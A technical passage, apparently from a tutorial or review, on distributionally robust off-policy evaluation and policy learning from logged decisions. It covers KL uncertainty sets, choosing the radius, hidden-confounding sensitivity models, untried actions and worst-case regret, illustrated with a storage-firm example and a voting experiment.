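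To find a plausible δ, they randomly split the training cities into groups of 20 and 80 and estimated the divergence between the groups. They sorted birth years into five categories and household sizes into four, added the divergence of the demographic variables to that of the voting histories, and used logistic regressions to estimate the change in people's response. They repeated this 100 times, and about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

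This probably understates the shift that a single city brings, because pooling 20 cities averages out many of their differences. KL divergence is convex, so the pooled group's divergence from the other 80 cities can't exceed the weighted average of the individual cities' divergences, and it may be much smaller. A radius of 0.2 may therefore be too small for far more than 10% of single cities. Measuring each city separately would have been noisier, however. With 40 demographic categories and 64 voting histories, noise alone would add about 0.03 to the estimated divergence for a city of average size (1,782 voters), and much more for a small city.

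The scores across the 101 held-out cities were:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest city | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.0386 | 0.0991 | −0.2844 | −0.1104 | −0.0686 | −0.0358 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.0989 | −0.2321 | −0.1007 | −0.0489 | −0.0223 |
| δ = 0.2 | 0.0368 | 0.0895 | −0.2314 | −0.0785 | −0.0518 | −0.0217 |
| δ = 0.3 | 0.0397 | 0.0864 | −0.2313 | −0.0677 | −0.0407 | −0.0190 |
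| δ = 0.4 | 0.0383 | 0.0863 | −0.2312 | −0.0677 | −0.0429 | −0.0202 |

The means are practically equal, since each has a standard error of about 0.01. The lower percentiles improve, and the 5th percentile is 0.043 higher at δ = 0.3 than with the ordinary tree. Taken at face value, these results show the worst-case trees doing better in the bad cities without doing worse on average, as they are designed to do.

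But the trees also change in a way that makes their scores less noisy. At δ = 0.1, one tree uses birth year and participation in the 2000 primary to choose between the Civic letter, the Neighbors letter and no letter. At δ = 0.4, the example tree sends nothing to almost everyone. The experiment sent nothing to five in nine voters and each letter to one in nine, so a policy that never sends a letter has five times as many matching records as one that always sends the same letter. In a city with 100 voters, the score of a policy that always sends the Neighbors letter has a standard error of about 0.15, against 0.06 for a policy that never sends anything. Even if both policies were equally good in every city, the scores of the policy that always sends the Neighbors letter would have a larger spread and worse low percentiles.

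The lowest scores look like noise of this kind. The reward subtracts at most 0.38 from turnout for any action, so a true value of −0.284 would mean that fewer than 10% of a city's voters turned out, compared with an average of 30% or more. Some of the improvement in the bad cities may be real, but this table can't show how much. It would help to compare only large cities and to add a column for a policy that never sends a letter.

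The invented costs also affect the comparison at large radii. Suppose turnout is exactly 30% without a letter and 38% with the Neighbors letter. At δ = 0.4, the worst case is no turnout without a letter and 2% with it, so the two values are −0.30 and −0.36. Almost no one votes in either case, so the costs decide the comparison. If the reward were simply a vote, the Neighbors letter would have the higher worst-case value at every radius until both reached zero. The study therefore shows that a large radius can make the choice depend on the part of the reward that doesn't vary, which here is the invented cost. It doesn't show that a cautious campaign should send no letter.

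### Accepting a stated loss

Si and colleagues call the choice of δ "more like a managerial decision" than a scientific procedure. An analyst can make this decision by setting a limit on how much ordinary value to give up for robustness. The analyst then finds the best policy at each of several radii, plots each policy's ordinary value, and chooses the largest radius whose policy stays within the limit.

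In the voting data, the ordinary value hardly changed between δ = 0 and δ = 0.4, so almost any budget would have allowed the largest radius and therefore the policy of sending nothing. Si and colleagues also trained policies at different radii and plotted their worst-case value at a fixed radius of 0.2. This value rose with the training radius at first, then leveled off above 0.2.

A budget describes what the firm can afford, which may be unrelated to how much the market will change. It also helps only when the firm is choosing among policies. For a single fixed policy there is no premium, because a larger radius changes the reported bound but not the policy. Plotting worst-case value against δ is still useful in that case, since it shows whether a conclusion holds at a somewhat larger radius.

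### Finding the shift that breaks the policy

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question around. Managers usually find it easier to name an unacceptable result than a plausible divergence, so they begin with a threshold v and look for the smallest shift that lowers the policy's value to it. In terms of rewards, this stability is

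I(v) = min { D(P ‖ P0) : E_P[Y] ≤ v } = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λv − log E₀[exp(−λY)] }

This is the earlier dual formula solved for δ, with λ = 1/α, so propensity weighting can estimate it from the same average.

If the storage firm loses money when fewer than 30% of customers buy, the stability of its target policy is 0.047. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is just the fall from 45% to 30% in different units. Stability is more useful for comparing policies with different reward distributions, or when reward amounts vary widely.

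Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to sensitivity analysis in medicine. People came to believe that smoking causes lung cancer partly because a hidden factor would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain the data. The weakness of the method is that someone still has to judge whether a shift of 0.047 is unrealistic, and for a company entering a new country it clearly isn't.

The same idea can test a ranking of two policies. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure how unstable a statistical estimate is under distribution shifts measured by KL divergence. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives the formula as exp(−D), where D is the smallest divergence that changes the estimate's sign. A value near 1 means a tiny shift can change the sign. Applying the s-value to the difference between two policies' values compares them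 under the same shift, whereas their worst-case values each describe a different environment.

For logged decisions, however, the divergence needed to erase a policy's lead depends on how each customer's responses to different offers are related. The target policy beats offering everyone a flash drive by 0.20 in America. If wanting cloud storage is independent of wanting a flash drive within each age group, a divergence of 0.088 is enough to erase that lead, and the s-value is 0.92. The required divergence rises to 0.223 if every younger customer who would buy a flash drive would also buy cloud storage, and falls to 0.055 if none of them would. Because each customer received only one offer, we can't distinguish these cases using this log, however much data it contains.

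The answer for a distant threshold is also hard to estimate when losses have no upper limit, because it depends on losses that rarely appear in the data. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator avoids this problem. If losses are exponentially distributed, the error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate for thresholds up to twice the average loss. At four times the average, it shrinks like n^(−1/4), so a log 100 times as long reduces the error only about threefold.

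They motivate the method with two models that predict healthcare use. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, the year of their training data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. In their experiments, the designs that the stability measure ranked highest performed well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

The analyst can also use robust satisficing, which means setting an acceptable result as a target and choosing the policy whose shortfall from it grows most slowly as the environment shifts away from the logged one. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds for this method and for methods that set a radius for the uncertainty set. In its comparison, methods with a radius do better when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Measurements from past environments provide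 roughly that kind of knowledge.

### Tuning on held-out environments

An analyst can also try several radii and keep the one whose policy does best in environments left out of the training data. Luong and colleagues tuned their transport radii this way in the stroke trial. The held-out data must come from different places or times than the training data, because a random split of one log tends to favor a radius near zero.

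The best radius δ depends on the criterion. In the voting study, δ = 0.1 has the highest mean, δ = 0.3 has the best 10th percentile, and δ = 0.4 has the best result in the lowest-scoring city, though only by a small margin. Anyone who picks a radius from such a table also needs to test it in further environments, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates true performance.

Radii tuned on old data can fail badly when conditions change. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calibrated transport sets to contain the true distribution 95% of the time, then tested them under conditions that included contexts outside the range of the earlier data and a deliberately wrong prediction model. Across 4,000 tasks, sets centered on a flexible model's prediction for each context contained the true distribution about 70% of the time, compared with about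 89% for sets centered on the plain historical data. The flexible model did worse despite using more information, apparently because it had to extrapolate.

If outcomes keep arriving, the analyst can adjust the radius as they come in. In a test with an abrupt shift, two procedures that did this covered about 95% of 1,500 time points, but they needed 123 and 292 observations after the shift to recover. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also adjusts the radius over time, multiplying a baseline by a factor updated only from past months. Such a radius is least reliable just after a change, and a firm with no European sales yet has no outcomes from which to update it.

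### Whether worst cases are too pessimistic

Nobody chooses a new market to make the policy perform badly, and many environments in a KL set are ones that nobody expects. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) criticizes the sets for this. A ball with no structure has to be very large to cover a sizable shift in one direction, and it then contains shifts of the same size in every other direction. For the storage firm, a joint set needs a radius of 0.193 to include the European market with 20% younger customers. The bound is then 0.158, although the target policy's value in that market is 0.36.

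One way to make worst-case evaluation less pessimistic is to keep the method and shrink the uncertainty set, though this works only because the smaller set rules out more changes. When the contexts have hardly changed, Wang and colleagues recommend guarding against reward shift alone. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) considers only shifts that a few parameters can describe, and *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds its set from the context and reward shifts that the analyst expects in the task.

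Defenders can also answer that the worst environment doesn't have to be plausible, because the bound concerns only the average purchase rate. At δ = 0.1, the firm's bound of 0.235 comes from a market with an odd pattern of purchase rates that will never exist, but a weak economy or a strong local competitor could also bring the average down to 23.5%. Whether the bound is too low depends on how likely such an average is. In the example with the age mix, this policy's purchase rate moves by a divergence of only 0.017, so a radius of 0.193 is much too large. That radius measures the shift in the whole environment but is applied to a single rate.

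The insurance argument is weaker than it may seem. In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, robust models did better on difficult subpopulations but somewhat worse on average. They acknowledge that the worst-case formulation doesn't by itself guarantee any improvement when the actual shift isn't a worst-case one. A firm can therefore accept worse average performance, experience a real shift and still gain nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad outcome would do. A failed promotion loses one season's sales, so a firm may do better to try the policy in a small market and measure the shift directly. A hospital would endanger patients by trying out a dangerous treatment rule, so it has more reason to accept a bound that will usually turn out to be too low.

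## What the bound leaves out: sampling error, hidden confounding and untried actions

A worst-case value calculated from a log is an estimate, and it can be higher than the true worst-case value. At δ = 0.1, the storage firm's target policy has a true worst-case value of 0.235, and with 1,000 records the weighted estimator has a standard error of 0.034. About half of such logs would give an estimate above 0.235, so the firm can't treat the estimate as a guarantee.

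The estimate tends to be too high in short logs partly because the logarithm in the objective makes it more sensitive to underestimates of the average of exp(−Y/α) than to overestimates of the same size. For the coin flip, where the best α is 1.06, the true average is 0.695. An estimate of this average that is 0.1 too low raises the objective by 0.165, but one that is 0.1 too high lowers it by only 0.143. The search over α adds a little more upward bias because it uses the α that gives the highest value in this log, which is at least as high as the value at the correct α.

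Both effects are small compared with the noise. With 20 matching records, the coin flip's estimate is too high by about 0.006 on average, nearly all of it due to the logarithm, while its standard error is 0.10. The bias also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### A lower limit for the worst-case value

The central limit theorem that Blanchet and colleagues proved for the weighted estimator gives a lower confidence limit. Let α̂ be the best α in the log and L̂ᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/α̂)/Ê(α̂) the factor by which the worst case reweights record i. Then

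standard error ≈ α̂ · √( Σᵢ wᵢ² (L̂ᵢ − 1)² ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

lower limit = estimate − 1.645 · standard error

If the storage firm's estimate is 0.235, its lower limit is 0.179. About 95% of long logs give a limit below the true worst-case value, and therefore below the policy's value in every environment in the set. The 95% accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that Europe lies outside the radius.

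The firm must also choose the policy and the radius before looking at the log. If it calculates limits for 20 policies and wants them all to hold at once with 95% probability, it can replace 1.645 with 2.81, which lowers the limit to 0.14.

This limit fails when the log contains no bad outcomes. The earlier policy earns 1 except for one failure in a thousand. If all 500 matching records are successes, every L̂ᵢ is 1, the standard error is zero, and the lower limit is 1, although the true worst-case value is 0.963. When rewards are 0 or 1 and weights are equal, an exact binomial calculation avoids this problem. With 500 successes in 500 records, the 95% lower limit for the success rate is 99.4%, and the worst-case value for that rate at δ = 0.1 is 0.934.

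### A set that shrinks as the log grows

An uncertainty set can itself produce a confidence limit, but for the policy's value in the old environment. Faury and colleagues used their KL set this way, in an approach called counterfactual risk minimization. *Improving Offline Contextual Bandits with Distributional Robustness* (Sakhi, Faury and Vasile, 2020) uses the lowest and highest averages in such a set as the ends of a confidence interval.

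For a one-sided 95% limit the radius is 1.35/n, which is 1.645²/(2n). Here are the two formulas, again in terms of rewards and without the cap on large weights:

Small sample: max over α of { −α log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−wᵢ rᵢ/α) ) − α · 1.35/n }

Changed environment: max over α of { −α log( Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−rᵢ/α) / Σᵢ wᵢ ) − αδ }

If the logs match the American purchase rates exactly, the storage firm's target policy gets these results:

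| | 1,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the small-sample set | 0.00135 | 0.0000135 |
| Small-sample limit for the value in America | 0.365 | 0.441 |
| Worst-case value at δ = 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Lower limit for that worst-case value | 0.179 | 0.229 |

With more data, the small-sample limit approaches 0.45, the policy's value in America, and the lower limit for the worst-case value approaches 0.235. The policy earns 0.25 in the market where younger customers' purchase rates swap. A firm that used the small-sample limit to forecast the policy's value in that market would overestimate it with 1,000 records, and by even more with 100,000.

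Both papers set the radius to a chi-squared quantile divided by n, which is 3.84/n for a two-sided 95% interval. This is the right radius for the chi-squared divergence in the form (t − 1)². KL divergence is half as large for small changes, so it needs a radius of 1.92/n, and using 3.84/n makes the interval about 41% too wide. Sakhi and colleagues nevertheless found close to the intended coverage with all four divergences they tested on two classification datasets, so their code may scale the divergences differently. Their intervals were far narrower than ones with guaranteed coverage at every sample size.

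The divergence mattered more for choosing policies, but its effect differed between datasets. On one dataset, two of the four divergences reduced the average number of wrong labels to 4.77, compared with 5.15 for the variance-penalized method POEM. On the other, the same two did worse than POEM (1.06 against 0.93). The choice of divergence matters less in long logs. When Faury and colleagues lengthened their logs by sampling new actions for the same contexts up to 256 times, the methods they compared became hard to tell apart, as expected when all the sets shrink toward a single point.

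*Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends such intervals to problems with many steps, and their length again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Predicting a single outcome

All the bounds so far concern an average over many customers. A doctor may instead want to know what could happen to the next patient. With enough data, a confidence interval for the coin flip's average reward narrows toward 0.5, but an interval that should contain the next reward 80% of the time must include both 0 and 1, however long the log is.

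Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, construct intervals of this kind from logged decisions. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that with a chosen probability, say 90%, the log yields intervals that contain the rewards of at least 80% of future cases. Suppose the storage firm records how much each customer spends. The method then works as follows:

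1. Find the largest possible weight B, and keep each record with probability wᵢ/B. The kept records have the same distribution as data that the target policy had collected itself.
2. Use some of the kept records to predict a low and a high quantile of spending for each type of customer, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles.
3. For each of the remaining kept records, calculate how much this interval would have to widen to include what the customer actually spent.
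4. Choose the smallest widening that leaves out at most k of these records. The number k is the largest for which k or fewer misses would have a probability of at most 10% if the true miss rate were 20%.

For the firm's log of 1,000 customers, B is 10, so step 1 keeps about 100 records. If 50 of them remain for step 3, k is 5, so the interval may miss 5 of the 50 records. A 20% miss rate would suggest 10, and the lower number allows for chance variation in the sample. With fewer than 11 records in step 3, no finite interval meets the requirement.

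Wan and colleagues tested the method on simulated logs of 2,000 records with an unknown logging policy. A competing method, which needs a model of the full reward distribution, generally fell short of 80% coverage because the model had the wrong form. The new method reached 80% in most cases, and its intervals were only moderately longer at 99% confidence. Errors in the estimated weights can still reduce coverage, by up to the average size of those errors.

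The average reward can fall below the lower end of a valid prediction interval. If a treatment gives 90% of patients a reward of 0.9 and the rest a reward of 0, the single point 0.9 is a valid 80% prediction interval, but the average reward is only 0.81. The 80% coverage is also an average over all patients, so the intervals could contain the rewards of nearly all younger patients and a much smaller share of older ones.

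These intervals assume that the environment doesn't change, but the worst-case calculation also applies to their coverage, because an interval either contains the reward (1) or doesn't (0). By the earlier table of success rates, an interval that contains the reward in 80% of cases in America contains it in at least 60.5% of cases in any environment within δ = 0.1.

### When the log misrepresents the old environment

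A longer log reduces sampling error but doesn't remove hidden confounding. Doctors once prescribed hormone therapy to prevent heart disease, partly because women who took it had less heart disease. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes how the Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomized trial of the therapy in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the therapy raised the rate so dangerously that the researchers stopped the trial early.

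A worst-case evaluation of the observational data would have centered the KL set on the wrong distribution. The set should be centered on P0, but the log does not determine P0 when hidden factors influence both the action and the reward.

A sensitivity model limits how strong the hidden factors can be. Kallus and Zhou use one by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan. The log shows the average propensity in each context, π0(a | x), while the true propensity e may also depend on something unrecorded, such as how keen a customer seemed. The model assumes that the odds of the action differ by at most a factor Γ:

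1/Γ ≤ [ π0/(1 − π0) ] / [ e/(1 − e) ] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2 and an observed propensity of 0.5, the true propensity lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so a record's weight could be anything from 1.5 to 3 instead of 2.

Suppose the firm made an offer to half of its customers and half of those customers bought. Salespeople may have favored keen customers, so the others might have been less interested. Under the model, each possible outcome of the offer would be between 1/Γ and Γ times as common among the customers who didn't get it as among those who did. With Γ = 2, at least 25% of the others would have bought if they had received the offer, so an offer to everyone would have led at least 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 37.5% of all customers to buy.

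For rewards of any kind, the worst case is that the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) of rewards are Γ times as common among customers who didn't get the action, and the rest are 1/Γ times as common. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use this closed form in each context and average the results across contexts.

The bound depends heavily on how many customers received the offer, whereas the KL bound ignores this. If half of those who received it bought, the bounds are:

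| Share of customers who got the offer | Hidden confounding, Γ = 2, no shift | Shift of δ = 0.1, no confounding |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.475 | 0.280 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.280 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.280 |

The middle column concerns what would have happened in America, and the right-hand column what could happen elsewhere. A firm that faces both problems has to combine them. If half the customers got the offer, the American purchase rate could be as low as 0.375, and a shift with a KL divergence of 0.1 from there could lower it to 0.171. A single KL set around the apparent rate of 0.5 would need a radius of 0.236 to cover both. This is more than 0.132, the sum of the 0.1 for the shift and the 0.032 between 0.375 and 0.5, because KL divergences don't add up along a path.

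### Loose and sharp confounding bounds

Some methods allow for confounding that is inconsistent with the log. Suppose the firm offers the same product to a random-looking half of each age group, and every younger customer who gets the offer buys but no older one does. If the weights only have to average correctly over all records with that offer, the worst-case weights are 1.5 for younger customers and 2.5 for older ones, and the bound is 0.375. But these weights imply that only 37.5% of customers are younger, when half of those in the log are. If the weights must average correctly within each age group, the bound is 0.5.

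Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, enforce this condition when contexts are continuous. Each context may then appear only once in the data, so enforcing the condition exactly for every context would force each weight to equal the ordinary one and leave no room for confounding. They instead require the errors in the weights to average to zero when multiplied by each of a limited number of smooth functions of context and action.

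Ishikawa and colleagues also replace the limit on the odds with a limit on the f-divergence between the observed propensities and the true ones. This set is easy to confuse with the one around P0, since both can use KL divergence and a radius. In their method, a radius of 0.1 limits how much hidden factors could have influenced past decisions but allows no change in the environment.

### Choosing Γ

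The analyst can't learn Γ from the log, just as they can't learn δ. Kallus and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden variable with recorded ones. If leaving out age changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5, the analyst can ask whether an unrecorded variable could matter more than age. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends examining the full range of policy values that a given Γ allows and collecting more informative data if that range is wide. A narrow range is reassuring only if the chosen Γ is large enough to cover the actual hidden confounding.

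Protection against confounding has a price, just like protection against a shift. In simulations, Hess and colleagues gave the robust methods the true Γ and measured how much each chosen policy improved on random treatment:

| True Γ | Inverse propensity scoring | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

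The ordinary method did best when confounding was weak but was almost useless when confounding was strong. Kallus and Zhou's method maximizes the guaranteed improvement over a baseline such as current care, so it returns to the baseline when Γ is large. This suits a hospital that must not do worse than it does now.

Hess and colleagues also created confounding in data from the International Stroke Trial. They removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then hid the pressure readings. If the treatment groups were of equal size and half the patients had above-average pressure, these removals change the odds of a treatment by a factor of only about 2. Yet their method did best at Γ = 24, so the best-performing Γ may be a poor measure of how strong the confounding is.

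Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, extend sensitivity models to decisions with several steps.

### Actions the log never tried

When only a tenth of customers received an offer, the confounding bound depends mostly on an assumption about the other nine tenths. Reweighting is impossible if nobody received the offer, because the log contains no outcomes for it.

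Suppose the storage firm wants to offer younger customers a new bundle and older ones a flash drive. The log would be the same whether every younger American would buy the bundle or none would. But the policy's value in America would be 0.65 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and its worst-case value at δ = 0.1 would be 0.43 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

A larger KL radius doesn't help, because the center of the set is unknown. If the analyst centers the set on a distribution in which every younger American customer buys the bundle, no radius adds a customer who refuses, since a KL set includes only outcomes that are possible at its center. A transport set can add refusals, but its radius is still measured from a purchase rate that nobody knows.

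The self-normalized estimator gives no error message here. Only older customers' logged actions match the target policy, so it returns 0.113 at δ = 0.1, the worst case for flash drives among older customers. A larger δ lowers this number but adds no information about the bundle. If the propensities are correct, the problem shows up in the average weight, which is about 0.5 instead of 1. A doubly robust estimator would use its reward model's prediction to fill the gap, with no residuals to correct it.

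A pessimistic analyst can assign the lowest possible reward to every decision the log doesn't cover. If the log covers a share c of the target policy's decisions and the lowest reward is 0, the average in the dual formula becomes

c · Ê(α) + (1 − c)

because exp(0) = 1. For the bundle policy this gives a worst-case value of 0.02. It is a valid bound, but it would be the same for any untried product. The learner of Luong and colleagues does something similar when it gives a context–action pair without records the full penalty.

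Assumptions about how people behave can give a more useful bound. Suppose a shop has charged $10 and $15 but never $12, and 20% of customers bought at $15. If everyone who would pay $15 would also pay $12, at least 20% would buy at $12, and the shop would earn at least $2.40 per customer. With a shift of δ = 0.1, that 20% could fall to 4.6%, or $0.55 per customer. There is no such ordering between a flash drive and a new bundle, so the firm would have to rely on a model or expert judgment.

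It could also try the bundle on a few customers, say 100 randomly chosen younger Americans. If 60 bought it, the 95% lower limit for their purchase rate would be about 52%. Ignoring sampling error among older customers, the policy's worst-case value at δ = 0.1 would then be at least 0.20, ten times the pessimistic bound.

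## Choosing a policy by its worst-case value

A firm that can estimate the worst-case value of one policy can compare many policies and choose the one with the highest estimate. If Π is the class of policies the firm is willing to use, the problem is to

maximize −α log Ê(π, α) − αδ over all π in Π and α ≥ 0

where Ê(π, α) is the weighted average of exp(−r/α) over the log, divided by the total weight as before. The storage firm has only four policies that make one fixed offer to each age group, so it can evaluate them all. With ten context variables there are far too many policies to list, and the firm has to search.

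Blanchet and colleagues alternate between the two unknowns:

1. Choose a starting value of α.
2. Hold α fixed and find the policy with the lowest Ê(π, α).
3. Hold that policy fixed and improve α with a Newton step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

One Newton step per round was usually enough in their simulations. Step 2 is the hard part, because a small change in a policy's parameters has no effect on the objective unless it changes the action for some recorded customer, and then the objective jumps. Linear policies score each action with a linear function of the context and choose the action with the highest score. For these policies, they replace the jump with a smooth probability of choosing each action and use gradient descent. For decision trees, they use a greedy search that finds the best single split, then the best split within each resulting group. This search can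 miss two splits that help only in combination.

Even if step 2 is exact, the procedure can stop at the wrong policy. Suppose Π contains only the coin flip and a sure reward of 0.45, and δ is 0.01. The sure reward is better because its worst-case value is 0.45, while the coin flip's is 0.429. But if the search starts at α = 5, −α log Ê is 0.475 for the coin flip and 0.45 for the sure reward, so step 2 selects the coin flip. Step 3 then moves α to 3.52, the best value for the coin flip. At that α, −α log Ê is still higher for the coin flip, at 0.465 compared with 0.45. Neither step can improve the objective further, so the search ends at 0.429. Starting from α = 1, the search correctly selects the sure reward.

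Since α is a single number between 0 and M/δ, an analyst can avoid this problem by running step 2 on a grid of α values and keeping the best result. Step 2 can still return a local optimum for any given α.

### Learning without recorded propensities

When the firm has to estimate its propensities, it would like to use a doubly robust estimate in the search. The localized estimator doesn't suit the search because it fits its regressions at a guess of α for one policy, and the best α for another policy may be far from that guess.

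Kallus and colleagues therefore estimate f₀(x, a; α), the average of exp(−R/α) for a given context and action, at every α simultaneously. They fit a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort the records into small groups called leaves, to predict the reward. For any context and action, each past record then gets a weight ωᵢ(x, a) that reflects how often it shares a leaf with them. The estimate is

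f̂₀(x, a; α) = Σᵢ ωᵢ(x, a) exp(−rᵢ/α)

The weights do not depend on α, so a single forest can estimate the regressions for every value of α. Kallus and colleagues insert the forest's predictions into the doubly robust formula, with cross-fitting, and again alternate between optimizing α and optimizing the policy.

In their simulation, this raised the worst-case value of the learned policy by about 1% at δ = 0.1, and by less at larger radii. It takes much more computation because every prediction sums over the training records. Doubling the log quadruples the running time, but only doubles it for the weighted method. The doubly robust objective is also not convex in the parameters of their neural-network policies, so they ran each policy update from ten perturbed starting points and kept the best result.

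Kallus and colleagues conclude that the weighted method is still attractive in many practical situations. They recommend learning a policy with each method and comparing the two policies with the localized estimator. Reserving part of the log for that comparison is sensible, because a policy's estimated value tends to be too high on the records used to select it.

### Worst-case regret

Blanchet and colleagues judge a learned policy by its worst-case regret within the class:

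worst-case regret of π = max over π′ in Π of V_δ(π′) − V_δ(π)

At δ = 0.1, for example, the storage firm's best policy has a worst-case value of 0.235. Offering everyone a flash drive has a worst-case value of 0.078, so its worst-case regret is 0.157.

Regret depends on how many different policies the data must distinguish. Blanchet and colleagues define the distance between two policies as the share of contexts in which they choose different actions. Let N(t) be the number of policies needed so that every policy in the class is within distance t of one of them. The complexity of the class is then

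κ = ∫₀¹ √(log N(t²)) dt

For a class of K policies, κ is at most √(log K). For decision trees that choose among five actions using nine variables, κ is at most about 10 at depth three and 15 at depth four.

Suppose rewards can take m different values, each with probability at least b for every context and action, and let η be the smallest propensity. With probability at least 1 − γ, the policy that maximizes the weighted estimate has a worst-case regret of at most

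[4M/(bη√n)] · [ 58κ + 40√m + √(2 log(2/γ)) ]

once the log is long enough for this expression to fall below M. (The constants are rounded.) There is a similar bound for continuous rewards. Since κ is multiplied by 1/√n, going from depth three to depth four takes roughly 2.25 times as many records to keep that term the same.

The radius δ does not appear in the bound. For continuous rewards, this is because if two reward distributions differ by at most g at every quantile, we can pair their outcomes so that no pair differs by more than g. The values of −α log E[exp(−Y/α)] for the two distributions then also differ by at most g for every α, and so do their worst-case values at any radius. Accurate estimates of the reward distribution of every policy in the class are therefore enough.

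The bound is too loose to guide the choice of sample size. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed 1, and the bound is uninformative unless it is below 1. For the storage firm's four policies, where η and b are both 0.1, the bound with γ = 0.05 first falls below 1 at about 2.6 billion records.

No learning method can improve on this rate. Blanchet and colleagues prove that with two actions and δ up to 0.226, every learning method has an expected regret of at least Mκ/(100√n) in some environment, provided n is at least κ². This lower bound depends on M, κ and n in the same way as the upper bound, but it does not contain 1/(bη), so small propensities and rare rewards may increase regret less than the upper bound suggests.

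When propensities are estimated, the regret bound of Kallus and colleagues has an extra term, the product of the propensity error and the regression's largest error over α. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the regret still shrinks like 1/√n. They also assume that the best α stays above some positive number for every policy in the class. With 0/1 rewards and δ = 0.1, this excludes any class containing a policy with a success rate below 9.5%. For pricing, Xu and colleagues similarly assume that every policy's worst-case value is positive. The pessimistic learner of Luong and colleagues also achieves a 1/√n rate for transport sets.

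### Regret against the best policy for each environment

A stricter standard would compare the chosen policy, in each environment, with the policy that is best there:

max over P in U(δ) and π′ in Π of { V(π′; P) − V(π; P) }

Blanchet and colleagues set this measure aside because it need not approach zero, however long the log is. In the storage firm's example, a set with a radius of 0.36 or more contains both America and the market where younger customers' purchase rates swap. Suppose a policy gives younger customers the cloud offer with probability q. It falls short of the best policy by at least 0.2(1 − q) in America and by at least 0.2q in the swapped market. For any q, at least one of these shortfalls is 0.1 or more, even if the firm knows both markets perfectly.

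Worst-case regret can reach zero because it compares policies by their lowest values, which may occur in different markets. A firm whose policy has zero worst-case regret may still enter Europe and find that another policy would have earned much more there. Someone who cares mainly about missed opportunities may prefer the stricter measure, which compares policies in the same market, and accept that part of the regret will never disappear.

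### A penalty on variance

If Π contains every possible policy, the worst-case problem has a simple solution for a given α. The average of exp(−Y/α) is a sum over contexts, so the best policy minimizes it separately in each one. When an action's reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², that average is exp(−μ/α + σ²/(2α²)), and minimizing it means choosing the action with the highest

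μ − σ²/(2α)

Suppose one offer earns 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.8, and another earns 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The ordinary rule picks the first offer, but the robust rule picks the second whenever α is below 3. A larger radius lowers α, which raises the penalty on variance. Blanchet and colleagues use this to explain why the voting tree sent almost nobody a letter at δ = 0.4.

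All contexts share the same α, and its best value depends on the rewards of the whole population. The best offer for one group of customers can therefore change when another group's rewards become more variable, even if nothing about the first group changes.

Whether the penalty is sensible depends on where the variance comes from. If a hospital measures recovery less precisely for one treatment than for another, the extra measurement error increases the variance of the first treatment's recorded rewards. The robust rule then penalizes that treatment for the error, even though the error will not hurt patients in any environment.

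### Why 0/1 rewards leave the ranking unchanged

When every reward is 0 or 1, a worst case over a joint KL set cannot reverse the ranking of two policies. Let p be a policy's success rate under P0. Then

E₀[exp(−Y/α)] = 1 − p(1 − exp(−1/α))

For every α > 0, this average falls as p rises, so the dual expression −α log E₀[exp(−Y/α)] − αδ rises. If two policies have success rates p < p′ and α maximizes this expression for the first, then the second has a higher dual expression at the same α. Using the second policy's own best α can only raise it further, so its worst-case value is higher. The only exception is when both success rates are at most 1 − exp(−δ), in which case both worst-case values are zero.

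For the storage firm, the ranking looks like this:

| Younger customers | Older customers | Ordinary value | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Flash | 0.45 | 0.235 | 0.153 |
| Cloud | Cloud | 0.35 | 0.151 | 0.081 |
| Flash | Flash | 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| Flash | Cloud | 0.15 | 0.020 | 0 |

The firm can still use the bounds to judge whether entering the market is worth the risk, but they cannot change which policy it should use. In particular, offering everyone the flash drive is not the preferred policy at any radius, although it would earn the most if younger customers' purchase rates swapped.

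The same argument applies to estimates from a log, since the self-normalized estimate of the success rate replaces p. It also covers randomized policies.

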